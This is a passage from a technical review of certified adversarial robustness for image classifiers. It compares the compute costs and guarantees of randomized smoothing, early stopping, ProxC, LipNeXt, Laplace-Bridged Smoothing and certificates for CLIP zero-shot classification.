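With a maximum of 100,000 copies and a tolerance of 0.05, the average on ImageNet at σ = 1.0 was 25,987 copies, and certifying 500 images took 250 minutes instead of 962. Giving every image 26,000 copies would take the same compute, but it gave an average radius of 0.917 instead of 0.958, and the radius of some images fell by as much as 0.35. The method gives more copies to images with a high vote share, which is where the table above shows the largest gains. It therefore certified 13.4% of images at radius 3.5, where 26,000 copies per image could certify none, but did slightly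 worse at small radii (31.8% against 32.6% at radius 1.0). On CIFAR-10, the same tolerance cut the number of copies by a factor of nearly five.

In step 3, the pilot votes help to determine N and also count towards the bound, but the Clopper-Pearson guarantee assumes that N does not depend on the votes. The effect is probably tiny with a pilot of 1,000. Leaving the pilot votes out of the final count would remove the problem and require at most 1,000 extra copies.

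The defender can save more samples by fixing a radius r in advance and testing only whether the image reaches it. The image does so if p exceeds the threshold Φ(r/σ), and for many images the answer is clear early on. If the threshold is 97.7% (a radius of 2σ) and half of the first ten copies disagree, there is no point in drawing 99,990 more. But the defender can't recompute the ordinary bound after every vote and stop once it clears the threshold. Each check is another chance for the bound to be wrong, and over many checks the total failure probability climbs well above α.

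Horváth and colleagues test in stages, using 100 noisy copies, then 1,000, and so on. They divide α evenly among the stages so that the total probability of error is at most α. This cut mean certification time by a factor of up to 55. Voráček replaces the stages with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for p after each vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain p, so the defender can stop as soon as one lies wholly on one side of the threshold.

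Voráček gives two constructions. The first computes a new interval each time the number of votes doubles and allows the k-th interval an error probability of α/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to at most α however long the sampling goes on. In the second, a hypothetical gambler bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p had some candidate value. If the candidate is correct, the gambler's chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α, here 1,000, is at most α, so the method rejects the candidate when this happens.

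Because the betting method can stop at any time, it needs about 460 copies to certify 2σ with a unanimous vote, compared with 301 for a fixed N. It still saves copies on average because most images don't need the full budget. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it needed an average of 531 copies to decide radius 0.5, 2,169 for radius 1.25 and 2,130 for radius 2, compared with 1,976, 3,593 and 4,623 for the staged method. With a retrained model, the savings over the staged method were smaller, between 17% and 47%. All of these counts are far below the customary 100,000.

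There isn't much room for a cleverer stopping rule. Voráček proves that the doubling construction narrows at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. For a yes-or-no decision the benchmark is a sequential test that Abraham Wald described in 1947. It has the unfair advantage of knowing the true vote share q, and for a threshold p₀ it still needs on average about

ln(1/α) ÷ [q · ln(q/p₀) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))]

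copies. At the 2σ threshold of 97.7%, that comes to about 1,500 copies for an image with q = 99% and about 39,000 for one with q = 98%. Images close to the threshold will stay expensive under any method that only counts votes. A deployed system would need a cap on N, since an attacker could otherwise submit such images on purpose to use up its compute.

Early stopping also helps less when the defender wants to know p itself. To narrow the interval for p to a width of 0.01, Voráček's methods needed about 200,000 copies per image on average. Early stopping saves little when the budget is very small, too. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) tried a stopping rule for finding an AI agent's most common answer. At a failure probability of 0.05, the rule could not stop before 53 unanimous samples, which exceeded the budget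 of 20. It needed that many because its bound is loose. Voráček's betting method would stop after about eight.

If the CIFAR-10 counts carried over to the diffusion pipelines on ImageNet, a decision with 2,000 copies would take between 46 seconds and just under two minutes, instead of four to nine minutes. Nobody has shown that they carry over, and harder datasets may have more images near the threshold. Stopping early saves total compute, but a service that already runs all its copies in parallel would gain little speed, because it would have to wait for some votes before drawing more copies. *RRISE* (2026) notes that all these methods lower the average compute but still run the model on noisy inputs for every request.

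### Many certificates, many chances to fail

The failure probability applies to each certificate separately. At α = 0.001, a defender who certifies m images should expect up to m/1,000 overstated radii, and the chance of at least one is up to 1 − 0.999^m, which is 63% for 1,000 images. The expected number of overstated radii is up to 50 for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, and up to 1,000 a day for a service that issues a million certificates daily.

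These are upper limits. An image whose true vote share is above α^(1/N), or 99.93% at N = 10,000, can never receive an overstated radius, because the bound cannot exceed that value. An overstated radius also doesn't mean that an attack exists, since the theorem assumes the worst possible base classifier. The effect on benchmark results is negligible, since one wrong certificate among 1,000 images changes certified accuracy by 0.1 points, much less than the uncertainty from testing so few images. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy because some certificates may be wrong.

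A defender who wants all the certificates to hold at once can divide the failure probability among them. For 1,000 images and a total failure probability of 0.001, each certificate gets α = 0.000001. The number of copies required for a unanimous vote to certify a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. At N = 10,000, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the ceiling from 3.20σ to 2.99σ, and 20,000 copies restore it. For a million images, α would be one in a billion and 30,000 copies would be enough. Images with a less decisive vote need a somewhat larger increase, about 2.4 times as many copies when α falls from 0.001 to 0.000001.

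Raising α saves correspondingly few samples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) runs its smoothing baseline with α = 0.05 and 1,950 noisy copies for the certificate, which caps the certified radius at 2.96σ. At α = 0.001, the same number of copies would reach 2.69σ with a permitted failure rate 50 times lower. The baseline still gives a pointwise guarantee for each image, while the paper's own method, which takes less compute, gives only a marginal one.

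Repeated attempts count as separate certificates too. If a defender reruns certification with fresh noise until an image passes, each run can raise the chance of a false pass by as much as α. An attacker can do the same by submitting one image a thousand times. Storing the first result and reusing it only partly prevents this, because changing a single pixel makes the image a new input. A public service should set α according to how many attempts it will allow.

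## Cheaper substitutes for the denoiser and the sampling

Even with early stopping and tighter bounds, a certificate still takes hundreds or thousands of noisy copies, and the denoiser must run on each one. Four methods published in 2025 and 2026 reduce the compute much further, but each gives up an advantage of denoised smoothing. Depending on the method, the defender has to train a new model, accept protection that holds only on average, or do without a valid proof.

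### The accuracy to beat

Sun and colleagues recently reran the 2022 diffusion pipeline on ImageNet with full smoothing at σ = 0.5. Its certified accuracy was 64.4% at radius 0.5, 52.4% at radius 1.0 and 34.8% at radius 1.5. Their own method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, chooses σ for each image. With a fine-tuned classifier, it reached 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%, which is lower at all three radii. The gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% they report for ImageNet are relative improvements over an earlier method with adaptive noise. Choosing σ for each image mainly helps a defender who wants one system for small and large radii. The method still certifies some images at radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none, and its plain accuracy was 74.0%, against 56.0% for σ = 1.0.

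The extra certificate for the choice of σ uses half of the failure probability, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two radii. Sun and colleagues don't report a time for ImageNet, but the extra certificate needs another 10,000 runs of the denoiser. That probably adds 50% to 100% to the usual four to nine minutes, depending on the classifier's speed.

DiffSmooth, DensePure and the fine-tuned pipeline of Hedayatnia and colleagues reach higher certified accuracy. Including them, the best ImageNet accuracies among the methods covered here are in the high 70s at radius 0.5, in the 60s at 1.0 and around 40% at 2.0. The test sets are too small to rank the top methods.

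### Training a classifier that needs no denoiser

Lei and colleagues drop the denoiser and train a single network, the Robust Representation Consistency Model, to recognise noisy images directly. Unlike the noise-trained classifiers of 2019, it uses an idea from diffusion models, which connect every noisy image to its clean original through a long series of intermediate noise levels. The network learns to give neighbouring points in this series nearly the same representation, the vector of numbers that a classifier uses to predict the class.

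Pretraining needs no labels. For a clean image x, it draws one noise vector ε and forms two noisy versions, x + tε and x + sε, where s is the next noise level below t. Both versions share the same noise, so they differ only in its strength. The network turns the first into a vector u and the second into a vector v, and training minimises

−log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, j runs over the images in the batch, and τ is a constant that Lei and colleagues set to 0.2. The loss is small when the network matches each noisy image to the right partner in the batch. Because every noise level is matched to the one below it, the representation of a very noisy image should be close to that of the clean photograph.

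A second loss matches two different alterations of the clean image. Without it, the network tended to learn trivial features and was hard to train. Fine-tuning then adds a classification layer and trains the network to classify noisy images, with an extra penalty when its predictions differ between copies of an image at the same noise level.

Certification works as before, with this network as the base classifier. The guarantee is still sound and pointwise, and the compute falls from N × (t_d + t_c) to N × t_c.

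On ImageNet, Lei and colleagues report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than the 2022 diffusion pipeline, and up to 11.6% higher at the larger radii, with 85 times less inference compute on average. The average reduction seems to depend on which models are compared. In their A800 timings, a noise-trained classifier takes 0.8 milliseconds per copy and the diffusion pipeline takes 23, a factor of 29. Even that would reduce the time for a certificate from four minutes to eight seconds. The method also beat earlier noise-trained classifiers by 8.5% on average with similar compute, and its accuracy was still rising with model size and batch size when the experiments ended.

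This method requires extra training because the defender must pretrain and fine-tune the network for it, so it can't protect a frozen model. A company about to train a new image encoder could include the extra losses, but Lei and colleagues fine-tuned with class labels, and a CLIP-style model would also have to match its image vectors to text. Like any method that removes only the denoiser, it saves a smaller share of the compute when the classifier is very large.

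### A linear approximation instead of noisy copies

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) aims to reduce N. Its method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, runs the classifier once on the clean image and calculates how noise would change the result.

1. Run the network on the image and keep the features φ(x), which are the output of the layer before last. The final layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W to get one score per class.
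2. Compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that shows how each feature responds to each pixel. For a small noise vector ε, the features of the noisy image are roughly φ(x) + Jε.
3. Treat the class scores under noise as Gaussian. Their mean is Wφ(x), and their spread comes from σ and J, plus an allowance for uncertainty about W.
4. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. The conversion formula is the "Laplace bridge".
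5. Draw 100,000 such lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and put the count through the Clopper-Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

The draws in step 5 take little compute because they don't involve the network. On an A100, the time per certificate fell from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 on ImageNet. For a small network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer, it fell from 691 seconds to 1.4. The network needs no retraining, but the defender needs access to its derivatives and to training data for the uncertainty estimate, so the method can't be used on a model behind an API.

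However, the resulting number isn't a valid certificate. The smoothing theorem needs a lower bound on p, the share of noisy copies that the real network assigns to the class. The Clopper-Pearson bound in step 5 accounts only for sampling error in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. The algorithm doesn't subtract anything for the difference between that distribution and the real network's behaviour.

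This difference can be very large. The linear approximation in step 2 is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet. A classifier trained on clean photographs may give stable predictions under tiny changes and still fail completely on heavily noised images.

The paper includes a theorem about approximation error, but it covers only step 4. The theorem bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the Gaussian model of the scores and the Dirichlet distribution. It assumes that the spread of the scores is small and does not compute the constant in the bound. Even if the constant were known, accounting for the error could greatly shrink the certified radius. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D can shift the probability of any event by up to √(D/2), so a divergence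 of 0.001 would reduce an estimate of 99.9% to a guaranteed 97.7% and cut the radius from 3.09σ to 1.99σ. A valid certificate would also need a bound on the error of the linear approximation across the whole cloud of noise, which is much harder to obtain.

The paper's own results show that the estimate can fail badly. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with classifiers trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certified 8.4% of images at radius 0, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 85.4%. With 100,000 real noisy copies of each image, ordinary smoothing measures the vote share p to within a fraction of a percentage point, so an image that it fails to certify at radius 0 almost always has a vote share of one half or less, or a wrong answer. If both figures come from the same network, as the description of the experiment suggests, the faster method produced false certificates for at least 77% of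 the test images. On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 0.4% of images and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 67.0%.

Noise training provides another check on Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. It makes a classifier steadier under noise and raised the ordinary certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 63.4%, but the figure from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing fell slightly. The paper attributes this to the approximation, which is most accurate when the class scores vary little. But an estimate of robustness to noise should rise when that robustness improves this much.

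A defender also can't make the certificate valid by applying it to some other classifier. The original network, run without noise, has no protection, and attacks of length 0.5 usually bring such networks close to zero accuracy on ImageNet, yet the method reports 58.2% at that radius. The approximation isn't a smoothed classifier in the theorem's sense either, because the theorem needs one fixed function for all images and the method makes a new linear approximation for each one. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing may be useful as a quick estimate for very small noise, but its radii shouldn't appear in a comparison of certificates.

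### A cheap test with an average guarantee

Zargarbashi and colleagues (November 2026) also replace most of the sampling with an estimate, but they measure and limit how often the estimate is wrong. Their method, ProxC, approves an image if the model is confident enough about a single noisy copy. Confidence alone doesn't prove that an attack would fail, so a calibration stage first uses full smoothing to find a safe confidence threshold.

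1. Collect n clean images, typically 200 to 500, of the kind that the system will receive. They need no labels. Run full smoothing on each and note which ones it can't certify at the chosen radius r.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the model's confidence in the class that won the vote.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold for which (1 + k)/(n + 1) is at most a target α_r, where k is the number of uncertified images above the threshold.
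4. For a new image, find the class by a vote of 50 noisy copies, draw one more copy, and approve the answer if the confidence in that class is above the threshold. Otherwise abstain.

Only the uncertified images count in step 3 because an attacker cannot change the answer for an image that full smoothing certifies. The threshold rule comes from conformal risk control, a statistical technique that limits a system's average error on new data without assuming a particular data distribution.

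An attacker's input doesn't come from the same distribution as the clean calibration images, so the target has to be stricter than the error rate that the defender is willing to accept. If the single-copy test approves an image with probability q, the smoothing theorem says that a change of length r can raise this to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). For an accepted error rate α, Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore calibrate to

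α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the target is 2.7%, so at most 12 uncertified images out of 500 calibration images may pass the test. The formula bounds the approval probability for one image, but it also holds for the average over images because the upper bound is a concave function of q.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with the noise-trained ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues. They report the certified ratio, which is the share of inputs that receive a certificate whether or not the predicted class is correct. At radius 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of inputs with 2,000 forward passes per input. ProxC certified 56.1% with 51 passes per input, 50 for the vote and one for the certification. When only correct predictions are counted, full smoothing certified 56.1% and ProxC 48.5%.

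A fallback version runs the full certificate whenever the single-copy test rejects an image. It certified 72.4% of images with an average of 829 passes per image. The extra 2.3 points over full smoothing match the 2.29% of images that the test accepted but full smoothing would have rejected, so they are not an improvement. The average of 829 passes assumes that the test rejects 39.9% of images. The standalone result implies a rejection rate of 43.9%, which would raise the average to about 907.

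The comparison with 2,000 passes somewhat overstates the method's advantage. A radius of 0.14 is only 0.28σ, which 14 unanimous votes are enough to certify at a failure probability of 0.001. Early stopping could probably settle many of these images with a few dozen copies each and keep a pointwise guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues regard early stopping as complementary, since it would also reduce the compute needed for calibration and the fallback.

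The target α_r shrinks quickly as the radius grows, from 1.6% at radius 0.25 to 0.41% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. With n calibration images, the rule in step 3 cannot reach a value below 1/(n + 1), so radius 0.5 needs at least 244 images and radius 0.75 about 1,200. At radius 0.5, ProxC certified 29.0% of ImageNet inputs, compared with 54.7% for full smoothing, and the fallback still needed 1,512 passes. At radius 0.75, the calibration failed.

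The method also works with a frozen diffusion pipeline. Zargarbashi and colleagues put an off-the-shelf diffusion model in front of BEiT and tuned only the threshold. With 51 passes, a certificate would take one to three seconds at the speeds measured earlier, instead of four to nine minutes. At radius 0.25, ProxC certified 58.6% of inputs, against 79.0% for full smoothing with 10,000 copies. At 0.5 the figures were 37.5% and 68.4%. A version with heavier calibration raised the result at 0.5 to 49.8% and reached 38.9% at 0.75. It draws 20,000 noisy copies for each of 400 calibration images, as much work as 800 ordinary certificates, but the defender does this only once. The smoothed pipeline had a plain accuracy of 59.4%, below the 77.1% that Carlini and colleagues reported at the same noise level. The certified accuracies from this test are therefore probably lower than they need to be.

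### Who is left unprotected by an average

ProxC's guarantee is marginal. If an attacker alters every future input by up to r, then on average at most 5% of these inputs will both be approved and have a changed answer. The average is over the clean images, the choice of calibration set and the random noise. A pointwise certificate instead applies to the specific image being certified, with a small failure probability that comes only from the noise.

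The 5% is a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones. With 56.1% approved, up to 8.9% of the approvals could be false. If a service receives a million inputs a day and all of them are under attack, the guarantee allows an average of 50,000 false approvals a day. In practice the rate should be lower, because an image that full smoothing can't certify isn't necessarily easy to attack. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to break smoothed classifiers, ProxC's average rate of false approvals stayed below 2% at every radius.

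False approvals, where full smoothing couldn't certify the approved image, are more common in some classes and among images whose confidence is only just above the threshold. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer were false, compared with about 4% for ships and horses. On ImageNet at the same radius, false approvals made up 4.3% of inputs in the worst 100 classes and none in the best 100. Sorting 1,000 classes by their results would produce some of that gap by chance, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a real one. In one band above the threshold on CIFAR-10, 10% to 11% of images were false approvals, compared with 0.1% in the tenth of images with the highest confidence.

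A separate threshold for each class would even this out, but at radius 0.25 every class would need at least 62 calibration images. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need at least 62,000 images, more than its whole validation set, and each image would need a full certificate. A model that accepts arbitrary classes or questions has no fixed list of groups to calibrate.

A more worrying problem for security is that the guarantee assumes the attacker doesn't choose the clean images. An attacker who finds vulnerable photographs and submits only those may succeed far more than 5% of the time. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Repeated attempts are also a bigger problem than with full smoothing, because the test uses fresh noise for each query. An altered image with a 10% chance of passing each query has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

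The error rate also depends on which images happen to be in the calibration set. With 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.12, the error rate on clean images averaged 2.8% over 500 random calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. A defender with an unlucky calibration set could therefore exceed the target without noticing. If users began sending different kinds of images, the guarantee would no longer hold until the defender recalibrated.

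The fallback version is also marginal, because every image that passes the low-compute test skips the full certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC to audit large datasets, monitor robustness, or decide which inputs should get the full certificate. These uses seem sensible, but ProxC is a poor fit for a system where one carefully chosen image can do serious damage.

### A network with bounded sensitivity

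LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, does without noise altogether. Its Lipschitz bound is 1, so its output can never change by more than its input does. If a network with two classes and a Lipschitz bound of K gives the score f(x), with the sign deciding the class, then the answer is safe within

R = |f(x)| ÷ K

With K = 1 and a score of 0.5, no input change smaller than 0.5 can flip the score's sign. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii against each rival class. Each certificate takes one forward pass, applies to a single input, and is deterministic.

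For an ordinary network, multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a value of K, but it is usually so large that the radius is useless. LipNeXt keeps K at 1 by using layers that preserve distances or shrink them. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Earlier designs kept their matrices orthogonal, or nearly so, through conversions at every step, which took so much compute that they limited the size of the networks. Hu and colleagues instead update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which they approximate with a few matrix multiplications. They correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

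Image networks must also combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions, which take weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution within a single channel preserves distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means it just shifts the image. The proof assumes that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of the four directions, and uses no other convolution. Removing the shifts lowered plain accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

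The two-billion-parameter version certified 41.2% of ImageNet at radius 0.14, with a plain accuracy of 57.0%. The 22.4% at radius 1 came from a second model trained for that radius. LipNeXt users therefore have to choose the radius before training, whereas with denoised smoothing they can change σ without retraining.

Doubling LipNeXt from one billion parameters to two billion raised its certified accuracy by only 0.9 points at radius 0.14 and 1.3 points at radius 1. An earlier network of this kind with only 86 million parameters reached 40.7% at radius 0.14 with extra training images from a diffusion model, which LipNeXt didn't use for ImageNet. LipNeXt improved more clearly on earlier results at radius 1, where the previous figure was 14.2%. Full smoothing of the 2019 ResNet-50 still certified 56.1% at radius 0.14, about 15 points more than LipNeXt.

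Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing can certify an image that isn't robust. They consider even a 0.1% chance of this unacceptable where security demands absolute guarantees, and they add that lowering the chance would take far more samples. This overstates the difficulty, because when the vote is unanimous, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a wrong certificate. Their deterministic proof assumes exactly orthogonal matrices and exact arithmetic, but they train in a 16-bit number format, so an absolute guarantee would also require bounding the rounding errors.

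The objection about compute is harder to answer, but LipNeXt cannot replace smoothing for an existing model. Hu and colleagues left out attention, the central mechanism of most large vision and language models, because it has no simple sensitivity limit. A developer would therefore have to replace the model's architecture and would currently lose much of its plain accuracy. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

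### Cost and guarantee compared

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. A dash means no comparable figure is available. The models and test images differ between papers, so small gaps mean little.

| Method | Network runs per image | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Works with a frozen model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion pipeline, σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 10,000 denoiser, 10,000 classifier | – | 64.4 | 52.4 | yes | pointwise |
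| Dual Randomized Smoothing, fine-tuned (Sun and colleagues) | 20,000 denoiser, 10,000 classifier, 10,000 for choosing σ | – | 60.6 | 48.0 | no, but a weaker version does | pointwise |
| Robust Representation Consistency Model (Lei and colleagues) | 10,000 or more, no denoiser | – | – | – | no | pointwise |
| Full smoothing of a noise-trained ResNet-50 (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 2,000 | 56.1 | 47.6 | – | no | pointwise |
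| ProxC on the same ResNet-50 (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 51 | 48.5 | 28.0 | – | yes, with a denoiser | marginal |
| ProxC with fallback (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 829 at radius 0.14, 1,512 at 0.5 | – | – | – | yes, with a denoiser | marginal |
| *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* | 1, plus derivatives | – | 58.2 reported | 46.5 reported | yes, with access to its internals | none that holds |
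| LipNeXt, a separate model for each radius (Hu and colleagues) | 1 | 41.2 | – | 22.4 | no | pointwise, deterministic |

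## What a certificate for a zero-shot classifier covers

CLIP picks the prompt whose vector, or embedding, is closest in direction to that of the image. In the versions discussed here, an embedding has between 512 and 1,024 numbers. CLIP scales them all to length one, so the closest prompt is the one with the largest inner product:

f(x) = the class c in the list V with the largest ⟨z(x), u_c⟩

Here z(x) is the image embedding and u_c is the embedding of the prompt for class c. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes this as building a classifier from the label text. Under smoothing, the base classifier therefore includes both the list V and the network's weights. A certificate covers one image and one list of prompts, so a new label or a new wording needs a new certificate.

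### How a new label changes the vote

Suppose a user classifies a photograph of a couch with a list of prompts that includes "a photo of a couch". At σ = 0.25, "couch" wins 99% of the noisy copies, and the certified radius is about 0.58. The user then adds "a photo of a sofa". The image embeddings stay the same, but the two prompts split the vote because they mean nearly the same thing, say 52% for "couch" and 47% for "sofa". The radius falls to 0.013 at best, and a test on 10,000 noisy copies would certify only 0.003. If "couch" drops to 50%, there is no certificate, even though CLIP still tells couches from dogs as well as before.

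The defender can avoid this by counting both prompts as one class. The merged class gets 99% of the votes, so the radius returns to 0.58. The certificate then guarantees that the answer stays "couch or sofa". The defender has to choose the groups without looking at the votes that go into the certificate, because grouping labels to suit those votes would raise the failure probability above α.

Removing labels is safer than adding them. A new label takes the vote of any noisy copy on which it beats the current winner and leaves the other votes unchanged, so adding it can't give an existing label more votes. Likewise, deleting a losing label can't reduce the winner's votes. A certificate for a long list therefore also holds, with at least the same radius, for every shorter list that keeps the winning label and the wording of the remaining labels.

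Labels can interfere with each other even when they aren't synonyms. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, tested one version of CLIP on the five insect classes of the 100-class benchmark CIFAR-100. Its accuracy fell from 81.2% with only those five labels to 57.0% with all 100. They also searched a large vocabulary for the most damaging additions, and found that adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" (the horse family) cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 52.7 percentage points. These figures are for plain accuracy, but every noisy copy that switches from the winning label to a new one also lowers the winning label's vote share. Someone who can edit the label list can change the answer without changing the image, and a certificate against pixel changes doesn't prevent that.

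*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) measured how small edits to a search query change the ranking of the results. Paraphrases and simplified syntax changed the rankings most, but edits to punctuation or capital letters also changed them more than their small effect on the text embedding would suggest.

### Reusing a certificate for similar prompts

In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) try to avoid computing a full certificate every time the prompts change. Their approach, Open Vocabulary Certification, has three versions, all of which assume that the defender has already certified the same image with other prompts. For ImageNet, they used the 80 prompt templates in CLIP's official repository, treating 70 as known and 10 as new. These experiments therefore tested new wordings for the same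 1,000 classes, but not new labels.

The version called Modified-IRS reuses the vote share p from a known prompt. If the classifiers with the known and new prompts disagree on at most a share ζ of noisy copies, the new one must give the same class at least p − ζ of the votes. Theorem 2 of the paper puts this into the radius formula, which in its short form becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

Showing that disagreement is rare takes fewer copies than measuring p precisely, so Nirala and colleagues use 10,000 copies to bound ζ, compared with 100,000 for a full certificate.

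Contrary to what they expected, prompts with similar text embeddings did not reliably produce similar votes. Even when the cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings was above 0.98, the winning class's vote share usually differed by more than one percentage point. CLIP's narrow margins help to explain this. Two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so replacing one prompt with the other can change an image's score by up to 0.2. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, the correct class led its closest rival by a median of only 0.005. Much of the change from rewording a prompt is the same for every class and doesn't affect the gaps between them, but the rest can easily exceed that lead.

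Modified-IRS therefore compares votes instead of text. For each image, it runs the new prompt on 10,000 noisy copies, using the same noise as before, and finds the known prompt whose votes match most often. If the two prompts disagree on less than 1% of copies, it reuses the known result. Otherwise it computes a full certificate. At σ = 0.25, about 30% of 500 ImageNet images had a close enough match.

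The table shows the average speedup over full certification. OpenCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on public data, and ViT-B/32 is a type of image encoder.

| Model and dataset | σ = 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 2.18 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
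| CLIP ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 3.27 | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.08 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 2.49 | 1.89 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 2.04 | 1.36 | 1.07 |

The speedup disappears as the noise grows because CLIP, which trained on clean images, becomes erratic and fewer prompts agree.

Even when it finds a match, Modified-IRS may do no better than certifying the new prompt directly from the 10,000 copies it draws anyway. For a class with 99% of the votes, direct certification gives a radius of 2.21σ. Reusing a 100,000-copy result gives 2.27σ if the two prompts never disagree, but only 2.08σ if they disagree on 0.5% of copies. Reuse gives a larger radius only if they disagree on less than about 0.1%. The method also picks the best of 70 prompts and then bounds ζ with the same copies, which makes the true failure probability higher than the stated one. Dividing the allowed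 failure probability by 70 would correct this with a small loss of radius.

### Storing the image embeddings

The second version, Cached-OVC, saves much more time. CLIP's image encoder doesn't use the prompts, so Cached-OVC can store the embeddings of all 100,000 noisy copies. For a new list of prompts, the defender embeds them, computes their inner products with the stored embeddings and recounts the votes. The certificate is identical to one from a full run on the same noise. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on ImageNet, this cut the time from 67 seconds to 1.44 on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU from 2018.

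Reading the embeddings from an external hard drive took up most of the 1.44 seconds, so faster storage would reduce the time further. The reading time depends on the length of the embeddings, not the size of the encoder, so caching speeds up larger encoders more. The largest encoder that Nirala and colleagues timed needed 579 seconds for a full run, and the cache made it about 1,000 times faster.

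| Method, CLIP ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Time for a new prompt | Storage | Valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 67 s | none | yes |
| Modified-IRS | 40 to 71 s | 40.1 MB per known prompt | yes, once corrected |
| Cached-OVC | 1.44 s | 204.8 MB per image | yes |
| MVN-OVC | about 0.5 s | 8.4 MB per image | no |

At 204.8 MB per image, the ImageNet validation set would take about 10 terabytes for each noise level. The third version, MVN-OVC, reduces the storage needed by keeping only the mean and covariance of the embeddings and treating their distribution as Gaussian. Under that assumption, the scores are also Gaussian because they are linear in the embedding, so the defender can draw 100,000 sets of scores without running the encoder or loading individual embeddings.

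The embeddings are not guaranteed to follow a Gaussian distribution, and at larger radii MVN-OVC sometimes overstated the true certificate. To compensate, Nirala and colleagues reduce the estimated vote share by 1%, a correction they acknowledge is a heuristic. With it, MVN-OVC almost never overstated the certificate in their tests. The result still isn't a certificate, but it is probably a far better estimate than that of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing because it comes from real noisy copies.

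Storing fewer copies is also a better way to save space than the approximation. The 1% reduction caps the radius at about 2.3σ, while the same 8.4 MB would hold about 4,100 real embeddings, which give a valid certificate of up to 2.93σ.

When defenders reuse stored copies, each certificate keeps its stated failure probability only if they chose the prompts without looking at how those copies voted. A defender who tries a hundred wordings on the same copies and reports the one with the largest radius has made a hundred attempts, and should therefore divide α by 100.

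### Denoising once for many label lists

Nirala and colleagues smoothed CLIP without a denoiser, and suggest image pre-processing as a possible way to make it more robust. Their cache should work equally well with denoised smoothing, although this is an inference that they did not test. An ordinary diffusion denoiser ignores the prompts, so the defender can store the embeddings of the cleaned copies and reuse them for any list. For L label lists on one image, the cost becomes

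time = N × (b × t_d + t_c) + L × t_v

where t_v is the time to embed one list of prompts and recount the votes. At the speeds of the ImageNet pipelines timed earlier, 10,000 copies would take four to nine minutes once. The stored embeddings would need 10 to 20 MB, and each further list would probably take a few seconds at most. Spread over a hundred lists, the denoising comes to between two and six seconds per list.

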